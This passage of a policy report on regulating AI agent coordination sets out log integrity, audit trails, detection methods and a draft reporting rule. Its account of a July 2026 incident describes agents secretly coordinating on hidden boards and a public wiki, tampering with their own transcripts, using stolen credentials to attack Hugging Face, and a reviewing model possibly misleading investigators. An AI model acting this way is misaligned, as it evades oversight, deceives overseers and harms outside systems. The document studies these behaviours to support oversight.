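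### What a chain leaves open, and how to cover it

An intact chain can still omit events or contain false entries. If the travel agent had also posted a note on a public wiki and the software had not recorded it, the three records would still match. If record 1 had wrongly given the customer's limit as 250 euros, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. If someone deleted the most recent records, the remaining ones would still match.

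Sequence numbers help inspectors notice missing records. If a gateway numbers each message the agent sends and the log jumps from 411 to 413, an inspector can ask for 412. The gateway has to assign the numbers, since an agent that wanted to hide a message could leave it unnumbered. Sharif's format gives each record a random code and a pointer to the previous record, but no running number. It ends each session with a closing record, so a log without one has lost its end or comes from software that crashed.

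When two companies record the same exchange, each record can reveal omissions and false entries in the other. Wijk and colleagues used this kind of comparison to check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant to the July attack. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. In a similar test on an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, they had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. They learned from this that the earlier set was far from complete.

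A company can also regularly deposit its latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service. The fingerprint discloses nothing about customers, and a SHA-256 fingerprint is only 32 bytes, so hourly deposits come to less than a kilobyte a day. The company could still rewrite anything it had recorded since the last deposit, which for a travel company that writes 300,000 records a day would be up to 12,500 records. The outsider should accept only one fingerprint per company for each hour. Otherwise, a company could prepare two versions of its log and choose between them later.

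Finally, the company should keep the record in storage that the agent cannot write to. This matters because OpenAI's agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts from July 2026. Agents also commonly edited logs within their reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system kept. Some entries, however, were already false when that system recorded them. Separate storage protects a record only from later changes, so a company also needs a second record, made by the tool or website that received the agent's request.

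The message board had weaker protection than the transcripts. By 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines that ran it, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the copy, but could not rule it out. A rule could require companies to save a copy of any shared place as soon as staff find agents using it, and again before rebuilding the server, as OpenAI did on 6 July.

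### Four ways to read the records

| Form of access | What the reader gets | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the records and produces them on request | Whatever the request covers | Days or weeks | The regulator has to know what to ask for, and the company does the searching |
| Continuous feed to the regulator | The same fields from every company | Minutes to a day | High cost, and one place that holds everybody's data |
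| Inspection by a licensed outside auditor | Full records for the auditor, a report for the regulator | Usually on a fixed schedule | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Researchers on the company's premises | Raw data and conversations with staff | After an incident, if the company agrees | The company largely sets the terms |

Producing logs on request is the cheapest form of disclosure and leaves private data where it is. It also works well with deposited fingerprints. A regulator that holds the fingerprint for 14:00 on 6 October can check that the log it receives is the one the company had at that time. But the regulator needs a reason to ask, and before July nobody outside OpenAI would have thought to request the contents of its store for software packages.

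A regulator can receive a continuous feed without first suspecting anyone. Germany's register of fuel prices works because a price is a short, uniform fact that drivers can already see. A feed of everything agents write to each other would be much larger, and much of it would be private.

An auditor can read material that a company would refuse to hand to a government, and report only the conclusions to the regulator. The weakness, as financial auditing shows, is that an auditor who annoys a client may lose the contract. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. For AI agents, the regulator could assign the auditor and charge the company a fee. The auditor's first task should be a completeness test like the one above, using a random sample of messages from the company's business partners.

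### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had closer access than any regulator is known to have had. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, and published on 26 August. A formal inspection might well have taken longer, though the agreement's terms also show that voluntary access is limited.

The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far its systems had been compromised, how it had investigated the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreement. The public therefore still depends mainly on OpenAI to learn when its staff knew about the message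 boards, which is the question that matters most to a regulator.

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers' private report had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. In return, the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

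OpenAI gave the researchers the data in stages. It first planned a two-day visit, during which they received about 285 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the message board. On 3 August the researchers proposed a wider set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because reconstructing everything would have taken much longer. The researchers returned on 5 August and afterwards reported that most of the relevant activity was probably missing from the data. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly complete data on 15 August. They learned only during this third visit that agents had altered some transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, as it could have, the public report would have lacked one of its main findings.

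The researchers could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, though OpenAI often provided what they asked for. They also needed a lot of computing power, because a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments. They used about $400,000 worth of usage of OpenAI's models for free. A regulator with the same files but no computing budget could have done little with them.

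They also disclose that their organisation relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They praise OpenAI for sharing so much so early, which seems fair, but a company with more to hide could have declined to invite them.

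A law could keep the advantages of this model and set the terms in advance. It could let the regulator choose the questions and dates, give researchers the right to test whether the data are complete, and require that the regulator receive an unredacted report. The company could still ask to remove trade secrets from the public version. Companies might then be less forthcoming than OpenAI was, so the law would also need a penalty for withholding data.

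### The US consolidated audit trail

The best-known continuous feed covers trading in American stocks and options. The stock market's Flash Crash of May 2010 prompted its creation. Exchanges and brokers kept their own records in different formats, and federal regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full account of an event that had lasted minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees these markets, responded with a 2012 rule ordering a single audit trail (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). It formally adopted the system in 2016, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash.

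The trail records quotes, orders and trades. For each order, brokers and exchanges report when it arrived, where they sent it, whether anyone changed or cancelled it, and its price if it traded. They mostly report by the next morning, using synchronised clocks and standard codes. The system then links the reports so an investigator can follow one order through several firms. CNA calls the trail the only comprehensive source of its kind and says the SEC has cited the trail's data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of other people's orders for profit).

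The cost far exceeded the plan. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), a summary of the commission's own review, gives an estimate of 55.8 million dollars a year from 2016 and a 2025 budget of over 248 million, more than four times as much. The 2026 budget is about 156 million. Storage was only part of the expense. The cuts the SEC (2026) approved in March included deleting data more than three years old, making fewer temporary links between the stages of an order, relaxing the rules for reprocessing late reports and dropping parts of a search tool. The commission expected these cuts to save 50 to 70 million dollars a year compared with the 2025 budget. A regulator planning a central feed of agent records should therefore not rely on estimates of storage costs, because linking and correcting the records may cost much more.

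The industry also fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that exchanges often pass the cost on to brokers, and that the trading firm Citadel Securities won a lawsuit over the funding in 2025. In that case, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order. In June 2026, the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, asked the SEC to pay for the trail and run it (SIFMA, 2026).

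Critics also objected that the government was collecting investors' personal data. Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto, called for abolishing the trail. In January 2026 the commission allowed the system to stop collecting and keeping customers' names, addresses and other identifying details. The trail still uses anonymised codes, so an investigator can connect orders from the same customer but presumably has to ask the broker who the customer is.

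On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the trail and pay its own costs with money from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies that own it today have made it hard to administer. Firms would report largely the same data as before. The rule would give access only to authorised regulatory staff, who could use the data only for regulatory purposes. The public has 60 days to comment after official publication. SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, wrote that the transition would probably not finish before late 2027.

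The trail is a fair precedent for recording agents' prices, orders and payments, but a weaker one for recording their conversations. Two brokers can report the same order in identical fields, whereas no standard set of fields could capture two agents' discussion of which fare to hide. The trail's history also suggests that lawmakers should decide who pays for the system and who runs it before anyone builds it, and should leave customers' names out from the start.

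### Algorithm codes in Europe and the IOSCO toolkit

European rules also require trade reports to identify the algorithms involved, a detail that would be useful for agents. Since January 2018, investment firms have had to report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm made the decision to trade, the report includes a code for that algorithm. A separate field identifies the person or algorithm that carried out the trade, so one report can contain two codes. A firm must give each algorithm its own code, use it consistently and never reassign it.

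This lets a regulator notice, without seeing the software, that one firm's algorithm repeatedly trades just after another's, and then ask both firms what the algorithms do. But each firm makes up its own codes, so a program bought by two firms appears under two unrelated codes. For AI agents, a report should also name the model's supplier and version, because competitors may be using the same model.

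On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together national regulators, also published a non-binding toolkit for supervising firms that use AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026), the toolkit covers areas that deserve attention, tools and sample questions for examining firms, and indicators of how widely firms use AI. The tools cover record-keeping, governance, outside suppliers and disclosure. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) adds that the toolkit calls for inventories of AI systems and logs of the outcomes they generate.

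The toolkit also warns, in a passage quoted by Mondaq, that an agent might pursue its goal by "engaging in collusive behaviors with other components or systems". A log of outcomes alone would not be enough to investigate this. It could show that two firms' agents had bought the same shares within a minute of each other, but not what the agents had exchanged beforehand.

Continuous monitoring appears to be rare, even in finance. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) reports from a survey of its members that authorities most often collect data through regular reports, examinations and conversations with firms, and that only a few use real-time tools. Most respondents do not use AI in their own monitoring. IOSCO suggests that authorities could share information across borders to reduce costs. It has since asked firms for evidence of how they keep records in practice,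 with a deadline of 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

### Privacy

An AI travel agent's log can show that a customer is pregnant, in debt or visiting a clinic. Privacy advocates can reasonably object that a rule meant to catch a few colluding agents would require companies to store such details about every customer. A leak would harm customers who had no part in any collusion.

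The usual reply is data minimisation, which means collecting only what a purpose requires. Judging by the American audit trail, investigators can do much of their work without names. The travel company could likewise send a regulator a code in place of customer 8841 and keep the list that matches codes to customers. This works for structured fields but not for free text, where a customer may write her name, her illness and her sister's address in one sentence. Software can remove many of these details but will miss some, so it is safer for the company to keep the text and send only the fields that identify agents, companies, times and actions.

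Customers in Europe can also ask a company to delete their data. Sharif's format allows for this with a replacement record, even though the chain shows every change. In the earlier example, the company could delete the words "orders a ticket for 230 euros", note that it had deleted them, and keep the fingerprint 28, so record 3 would still match. The software can also compute an optional second fingerprint from the full content before removing anything, which would let someone with another copy of the text prove that it was genuine.

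A company could misuse this by deleting an embarrassing message and claiming that a customer had asked it to. The replacement record should therefore state who requested the deletion and when. A company under investigation should also have to keep the relevant text until the investigation ends.

### Trade secrets

Logs can contain an agent's instructions, the discounts a supplier offers and the highest price a buyer will pay. Companies fear that officials could leak them or later work for a competitor. In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed that firms keep the source code of their trading algorithms ready for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly, and the commission proposed a version with more safeguards in 2016 before withdrawing the plan in 2020.

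Fingerprints allow some checking of records without disclosing the messages. The travel company and the booking company could each compute a fingerprint of every message they exchange and send it to an independent register. If the two fingerprints match, the companies have recorded the same text, and if only one arrives, one company has left the message out. In a dispute, a court can ask for the text and check it against the fingerprint.

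A fingerprint of the text alone can reveal what a short message says. If a message contains only "180 euros", an official could compute the fingerprints of every amount from 1 to 1,000 euros and see which one matches. The two companies can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before computing its fingerprint, and keeping the number with the text. The register would still show who dealt with whom and how often, which may itself be a trade secret. A company that deposits a single fingerprint of its whole log every hour reveals much less, but the register can then no longer match individual messages.

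Matching fingerprints also cannot show whether the content is lawful. If the twelve travel companies' agents agree with the booking agent to hide the cheapest fare and all of them log the agreement correctly, every fingerprint will match.

### Concentration of power

The most serious objection to a central feed is that whoever controls it could misuse it. If agents come to handle much of people's shopping, work and correspondence, a government that could read all their messages would know more about its citizens than any government has before, and could use that knowledge against journalists or political opponents. A private company holding the same records would also be very powerful, and Chan and colleagues gave a similar warning about the few firms that host most agents. A law may restrict access to authorised staff, as the proposed American rule does, but a later government can change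 the law and would still have the data.

Access by warrant reduces this danger. Companies would keep the text, and officials could read it only after a judge had approved a request for particular agents, tasks and dates. Waiting for a judge would give companies time to delete evidence, so the regulator should be able to order them to preserve records immediately, before it is allowed to read them. American law already lets the government require email providers to preserve records for 90 days while it applies for a court order.

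If the regulator needs a warrant to see any records, it must first give a judge grounds for suspicion, and agents may coordinate for weeks without giving any. Regulators didn't know about the July message board, and a warrant requirement for all records would not have changed that. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator routinely receive fingerprints and a few standard fields, such as the number of messages between each pair of companies, and require a warrant for the text. Even those fields would reveal business relationships, so the law should set a date for deleting them.

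Regulators should also have to log their own access. Each time an official opens the text of a task, the system could record the official's name, the warrant and the time in a separate hash chain, and deposit the latest fingerprint with a court. After the investigation, the company could find out who had read its customers' messages, and the court could check whether anyone had removed an entry.

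## Finding coordination in the records and deciding when to report it

A regulator with permission to read agents' records still has to find the coordination in them. The part of OpenAI's package store where agents met in July 2026 held about 20 million files and folders, most of which were not messages. Wijk and colleagues searched this material and the agents' transcripts in several ways and checked how well some of the searches worked.

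### Mapping contacts and shared places

The simplest map has a dot for each agent and a line between any two that exchanged a message. For the twelve travel companies, the map should look like a star, with a line from each travel agent to the booking agent and none between the travel agents. For agents that a developer meant to isolate, as in OpenAI's July test, the map should have no lines.

The map is hard to draw because agents choose their own names. Agents on the German wiki used over 3,700 names, according to the researchers' own account, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. For the July board, Wijk and colleagues had a model read every transcript in stretches and list, for each stretch, the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. They then matched writers with readers. This method found about 110,000 messages, while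 the board held just over 70,000 messages and files. The first count was probably higher because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

They also scored each message by how much it changed what its reader did next, and a small share of the messages had most of the influence. The most influential was a bundle of code for planting modified software in the store, which a map that only counts messages would weight the same as a greeting.

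Shared places are easier to find than networks. An investigator lists every location that agents can write to, counts the separate agents that write there, and flags any location used by agents with unrelated tasks. A limit of ten writers would have flagged the July board within three hours, by which time 53 agents had posted. Edits to the nearly abandoned wiki jumped so sharply that even an alarm that ignored authors would have worked. The contents can also reveal a shared place. Apart from the messages, under 5% of the entries in that part of OpenAI's store looked like ordinary use.

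Two searches that OpenAI ran for transcripts show the value of starting from the place where agents exchange messages. In the first, OpenAI looked for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems or of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. It later checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and only 25% of them came from agents in the transcripts it had found. In the second, it looked for any agent that had touched the board's location in the store, and the resulting transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

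The comparison is imperfect. The first set of search terms also included the board's location, so part of the gap must come from how OpenAI combined the terms or chose among the results. The second search worked only because OpenAI already knew the location, but agents had also used at least two other spots in the same store and shared files on outside services.

### Matching times

If one agent repeatedly acts on something another wrote minutes earlier, the two are probably connected. To judge this, investigators need to know how often such timing would occur by chance. Two agents that each change a fare once a day at random times will make their changes within ten minutes of each other on about one day in 72. If they do so on 20 days out of 30, something links them, though the link may only be that both respond to an airline that publishes new fares at nine every morning.

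Timing linked the wiki's readers to its writers. According to collusion.wiki, nearly all the edits came from Microsoft Azure's computers, and the tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages usually requested the same page within several minutes of an edit. On 20 June, an agent posted a trick for getting around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed that it had worked.

The July transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, with no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They used these times as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the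 estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, because known times were scarce in that part of the transcript. Requiring an exact time on every record would make this estimation unnecessary.

### Sorting messages with a model

Investigators can sort many messages without AI. Wijk and colleagues wrote simple text patterns that sorted about 93% of the board's entries into files, questions, results, shared ideas, coordination and automated logs. Most of the rest were probably pieces of files. Such patterns need little computation but can misclassify entries. One meant to find automatic messages about how the test scored answers matched 351 entries, most of which the investigators think are false alarms.

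To answer questions about behaviour, the investigators ran what they call sweeps. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, explained each choice and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, on subjects such as deceiving people, helping other agents and attacking Hugging Face.

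A sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which between three and six were real. A sweep for altered transcripts led to 96 confirmed cases but missed others, including one by the agent that founded the board. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this kind of tampering completely. Results also depended on how the question was worded. About 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering under a strict definition, and about 50% under a looser one.

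The model's reviews could also favour the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model replied that the first review may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

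Models' written reasoning often shows why an agent sent a message. If that reasoning keeps becoming less informative, as it did with OpenAI's Astra, sorting by purpose may also get harder.

### Comparing agents with and without contact

A map or a timing match can show that agents were in contact, but not that the contact changed anything. To show that, an investigator needs to compare them with similar agents that had no contact. If eight of the twelve travel agents read the notes in the booking system and four did not, the regulator can check whether the cheapest fare disappeared only for customers of the eight.

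Wijk and colleagues could not make this comparison for the July board because they studied only agents that had used it, but they could compare the same agents before and after an event. After one agent reported a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. This rise strongly suggests the news spread through the board, though agents that launched together might have reached the same idea at about the same time.

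Agents may also seek contact because their situation is already different. Many of the agents on the July board had impossible tasks, which made them more likely both to look for help and to cheat. An investigator should therefore compare agents with the same task or, better, rerun one agent with the messages removed.

| Method | Result in the July case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search for signs of intrusion | Found the authors of about 25% of attack messages | Misses agents that prepared or helped |
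| Search for the shared place | Covered well over 95% of the board's activity | Someone must know the place |
| Reconstructed times | Typical error of 12 seconds | Errors of hours where known times are scarce |
| Sweep for agents that considered alerting a human | 3 to 6 of 10 hits were real | Unknown number missed |
| Sweep for altered transcripts | 96 confirmed cases | Missed several known ones |

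### One million sessions and ten real cases

These results give little indication of how often the methods would flag innocent agents, because nearly every transcript came from an agent that had used the board. A regulator screening ordinary traffic would mostly see transcripts from innocent agents.

Suppose a regulator screens one million agent sessions a day, of which ten involve improper coordination. Its detector catches 99% of improper sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day, it will catch 9.9 of the ten improper sessions and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the regulator needs about 210 people working full time to find about ten cases a day.

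The table shows what a second check or a narrower search would change. The narrower search covers only sessions that write where agents on other tasks can read, which are assumed to number 20,000 and to include nine of the ten improper sessions.

| Approach | Flags a day | Real cases among them | Share that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all sessions | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,670 |
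| Second, independent check of equal quality | 110 | 9.8 | 9% | 18 |
| Second check that repeats half the false alarms | 5,010 | 9.8 | 0.2% | 835 |
| One detector, shared places only | 209 | 8.9 | 4% | 35 |
| Shared places only, with an independent second check | 11 | 8.8 | 82% | 2 |

The second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Asking the same model twice would probably give a result closer to the third row. A better second check would use another kind of evidence, such as whether the agent neglected its own task. In this example, narrowing the search misses one case in ten, and the regulator would not know which.

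Counting flags by place helps even more, because coordination involves groups. Suppose the million sessions use 20,000 places, with 50 sessions in each, and all ten improper sessions use the same place. An innocent place will get half a false flag a day on average. About one in 7,000 will get five or more by chance, which is roughly three places a day. The place with the ten improper sessions will almost certainly get at least five. The regulator then has about four places to examine, including the one with the improper sessions. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but copies of one model doing similar jobs will often set off the same false alarm together, so more innocent places would reach five flags.

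### The cost of reading the records

The July investigation involved $400,000 worth of model use, or about $308 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. If the twelve sweeps had accounted for all of it, each sweep would have cost about $26 per transcript. The sweeps must have cost less than that, because the investigators used the models for much else.

At 308 dollars each, the 10,010 daily flags would cost 3.1 million dollars a day, or over a billion dollars a year. The 11 daily flags in the last row of the table would cost about 1.2 million dollars a year. Most bookings would also be far cheaper to read than the July transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If those transcripts averaged five million tokens, the same treatment of a 20,000-token booking session would cost about 1.20 dollars, and a single sweep would cost 10 cents. But at a million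 such sessions a day, one sweep of each would still cost about 100,000 dollars a day.

A public agency should therefore start with cheap methods. Counting writers and searching for a location need no AI model, and a plain text search found nearly all the agents on the July board. The agency can then pay for models to read only the transcripts from a suspicious place. With 2 million dollars a year for model use, it could carry out about five investigations the size of the July one.

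It would also need people and processing capacity. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and much of the following weeks revising their report. OpenAI raised their limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. On the five-million-token assumption, reading all the transcripts once would take 2.7 hours at the old limit and 16 minutes at the new one. An agency should agree on such limits with a supplier before it needs the capacity.

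The models worked quickly but unreliably. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. An agency could reduce the risk by having a second developer's model repeat a sample of the analysis and paying people to read some transcripts that no sweep flagged.

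### Searching from outside

The researchers who found the agent activity on the German wiki had no company logs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that they discovered it in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, they were searching the internet for signs that agents might be communicating through public websites. This approach starts from the places where an agent could leave text that another agent can read, and it does not require knowing who runs the agents or what their tasks are.

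Agents can also leave text on sites that aren't forums. The agents on the wiki had permission only to read the web, but a request for a page can carry text, and some sites store that text, so the agents' requests worked as edits. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes another example at Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page lists requests to its website. Agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries and somebody's access key into the public log. Researchers also found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

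After the wiki became public, others looked for similar agent activity elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios reported that he was sharing new sites within hours.

Public records also helped the researchers identify the likely company. Collusion.wiki reports that 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Azure, which OpenAI uses heavily, and that many agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Thirteen of the IP addresses that later visited the pages belonged to blocks registered to OpenAI. Together, these facts are good evidence of who ran the agents but not proof, since anyone can choose a name and rent Azure computers. A regulator, unlike the researchers, could then order the company to say whether the traffic was its own.

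Regulators could run such searches for very little money:

1. List the kinds of public places where a visitor can leave text without an account, including pages that display requests or visitor statistics.
2. Look for quiet pages that suddenly become busy, and for phrases and names known from earlier cases.
3. Save a copy immediately. DSE wiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, so some deleted pages are already lost.
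4. Compare the visitors' addresses with public registries and with the lists that AI companies publish for their own tools.
5. Ask the companies to confirm or deny, and tell the site's owner.

Investigators should take care when visiting the wiki, because it publishes its visitors' addresses. The researchers noticed OpenAI's visits this way, and a company or an agent could notice a regulator's visits too.

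Public searches could not have found the July board, which was on OpenAI's own servers, and volunteers have not traced most of the later finds to any company.

Collecting news reports is a poor substitute for searching the records. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the wiki incident, both dated 4 September 2026, the day the story broke. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives the start as May 2023, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives it as spring 2024. A regulator that relied on these entries would have counted one event twice and recorded the wrong year both times.

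### A draft reporting trigger

Existing legal reporting deadlines start with serious harm, so companies can lawfully stay silent about agents that have only begun to coordinate. A reporting trigger for coordination could instead combine four facts that staff can check, since none works well alone: whether the agents used an unapproved channel, how many took part, how long the exchange lasted, and whether it had any effect outside the company.

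| Condition on its own | What it would miss | What would flood the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved channel | Improper deals through approved channels, and pricing agents that exchange no messages | Every stray note or leftover file |
| Ten or more agents | Small groups, and groups spread across several companies | Ordinary teams of agents |
| At least 24 hours | Brief exchanges that do damage quickly | Every shared folder |
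| Effect outside the company | Boards on a company's own servers before they do harm | Every mistaken order or form |

A workable rule could read as follows:

*A company must notify the regulator when it has reason to believe that agents working on separate tasks have exchanged information through a channel it had not approved, and either of these is true:*

- *Ten or more agents used the channel over a period of at least 24 hours. If agents open a new channel within 30 days of the company closing one, the two count as one.*
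- *Agents that used the channel changed, copied or used something on a system outside the company without its owner's permission.*

Each separately started run should count as one agent. Otherwise, a company could describe 1,200 runs of the same model as a single agent. The company should write its list of approved channels beforehand. The 30-day provision covers what happened in July, when OpenAI's rebuild erased one board and agents started new ones two days later.

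The numbers are judgments, but the July case shows that much higher ones could apply too late. A limit of 1,000 agents might not have applied until the attack was under way. A seven-day requirement would have applied on 15 July, two days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

The Lisbon booking would not trigger a report, because both companies approved the channel. Notes between the twelve travel agents in the booking system's comments field would trigger one, but each travel company would see only its own agent in the system. The booking company can count all twelve, so the duty to report should also apply to businesses that run platforms. Volunteers such as the wiki's moderator should be allowed to report but not required to.

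### Both cases under three clocks

The table applies deadlines of 24 hours, seven days and 15 days to the wiki and to OpenAI's store. Each deadline runs from when staff have the facts, except in the third row, where it runs from a hypothetical alert, triggered by an automatic count of writers once the July board had been running for a day.

| Clock starts | 24 hours | 7 days | 15 days | What happened |
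|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, 21 June: first visits from OpenAI's addresses | 22 June | 28 June | 6 July | The public learned on 4 September |
| First store board, 27 June: responders identify it | 28 June | 4 July | 12 July | Agents took data from Hugging Face on 11 July |
| July board, late on 9 July: if a count had alerted staff | 10 July | 16 July | 24 July | Agents took data from Hugging Face on 11 July |
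| July board, 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 21 July | 27 July | 4 August | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |

The wiki meets the second condition from its first edit, because the agents were changing somebody else's website without permission. As with the existing legal deadlines, the length of the deadline matters little here, since even a 15-day deadline would have expired before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. If the people responsible learned of the pages only on 26 June, when 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited, every deadline moves five days later.

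The length of the reporting deadline matters more for the store. A seven-day deadline running from 27 June would have required a report before the July tests, but a 15-day deadline would have expired a day after agents broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear from OpenAI's published chronology whether the responders counted the agents, so the company could argue that it did not yet know there were ten. The rule should therefore give staff who find an unapproved channel three days to count its users. This would also have covered the team that saw a single agent using the board around 26 May.

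For the July board, only the 24-hour clock would have required a report before an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. The report would have been due at about 23:00 UTC on Friday 10 July, less than six hours before that, and few regulators could act that fast on a Friday night. But agents had gained control of a customer's rented machine at the cloud company Modal on the morning of 9 July, so with good monitoring the second condition could have started the clock half a day sooner.

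Requiring a report within 24 hours for every case would overwhelm the regulator. Suppose 5,000 companies each find one stray message between agents a week. If every message required a report that took an hour to read, the regulator would need 125 full-time readers. If companies only had to report messages that met either condition, and one in 200 did, there would be 25 reports a week. A company should also be able to combine related minor findings in a single report.

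Early reports will also contain mistakes, since even the July investigators learned late that agents had altered transcripts. A first notice should therefore give only the channel's location, the date staff found it, the approximate number of agents, whether the channel is still open, and whether anyone outside the company has been affected. Companies should send it within 24 hours if the channel is still open or outsiders are affected, and within seven days otherwise. A full account could follow after 15 days, with corrections later.

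This trigger would partly answer Fernández Ashman and colleagues' criticism of Europe's draft guidelines, because it does not require any single event to be serious. The clock should also start when a site owner or researcher sends the company credible evidence, so that outsiders have a role.

The main objection to a duty based on knowledge is that it gives companies a reason not to look. A company that never counts the writers in its package store will never have reason to believe that there are ten. Regulators could address this by requiring developers and large deployers to run the count every day on any place their agents share, and to keep the results. The count takes little work, and an inspector can repeat it from the same records. A company that counts and reports promptly should face no penalty for the channel itself, because otherwise its lawyers would have a reason to discourage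 staff from investigating.
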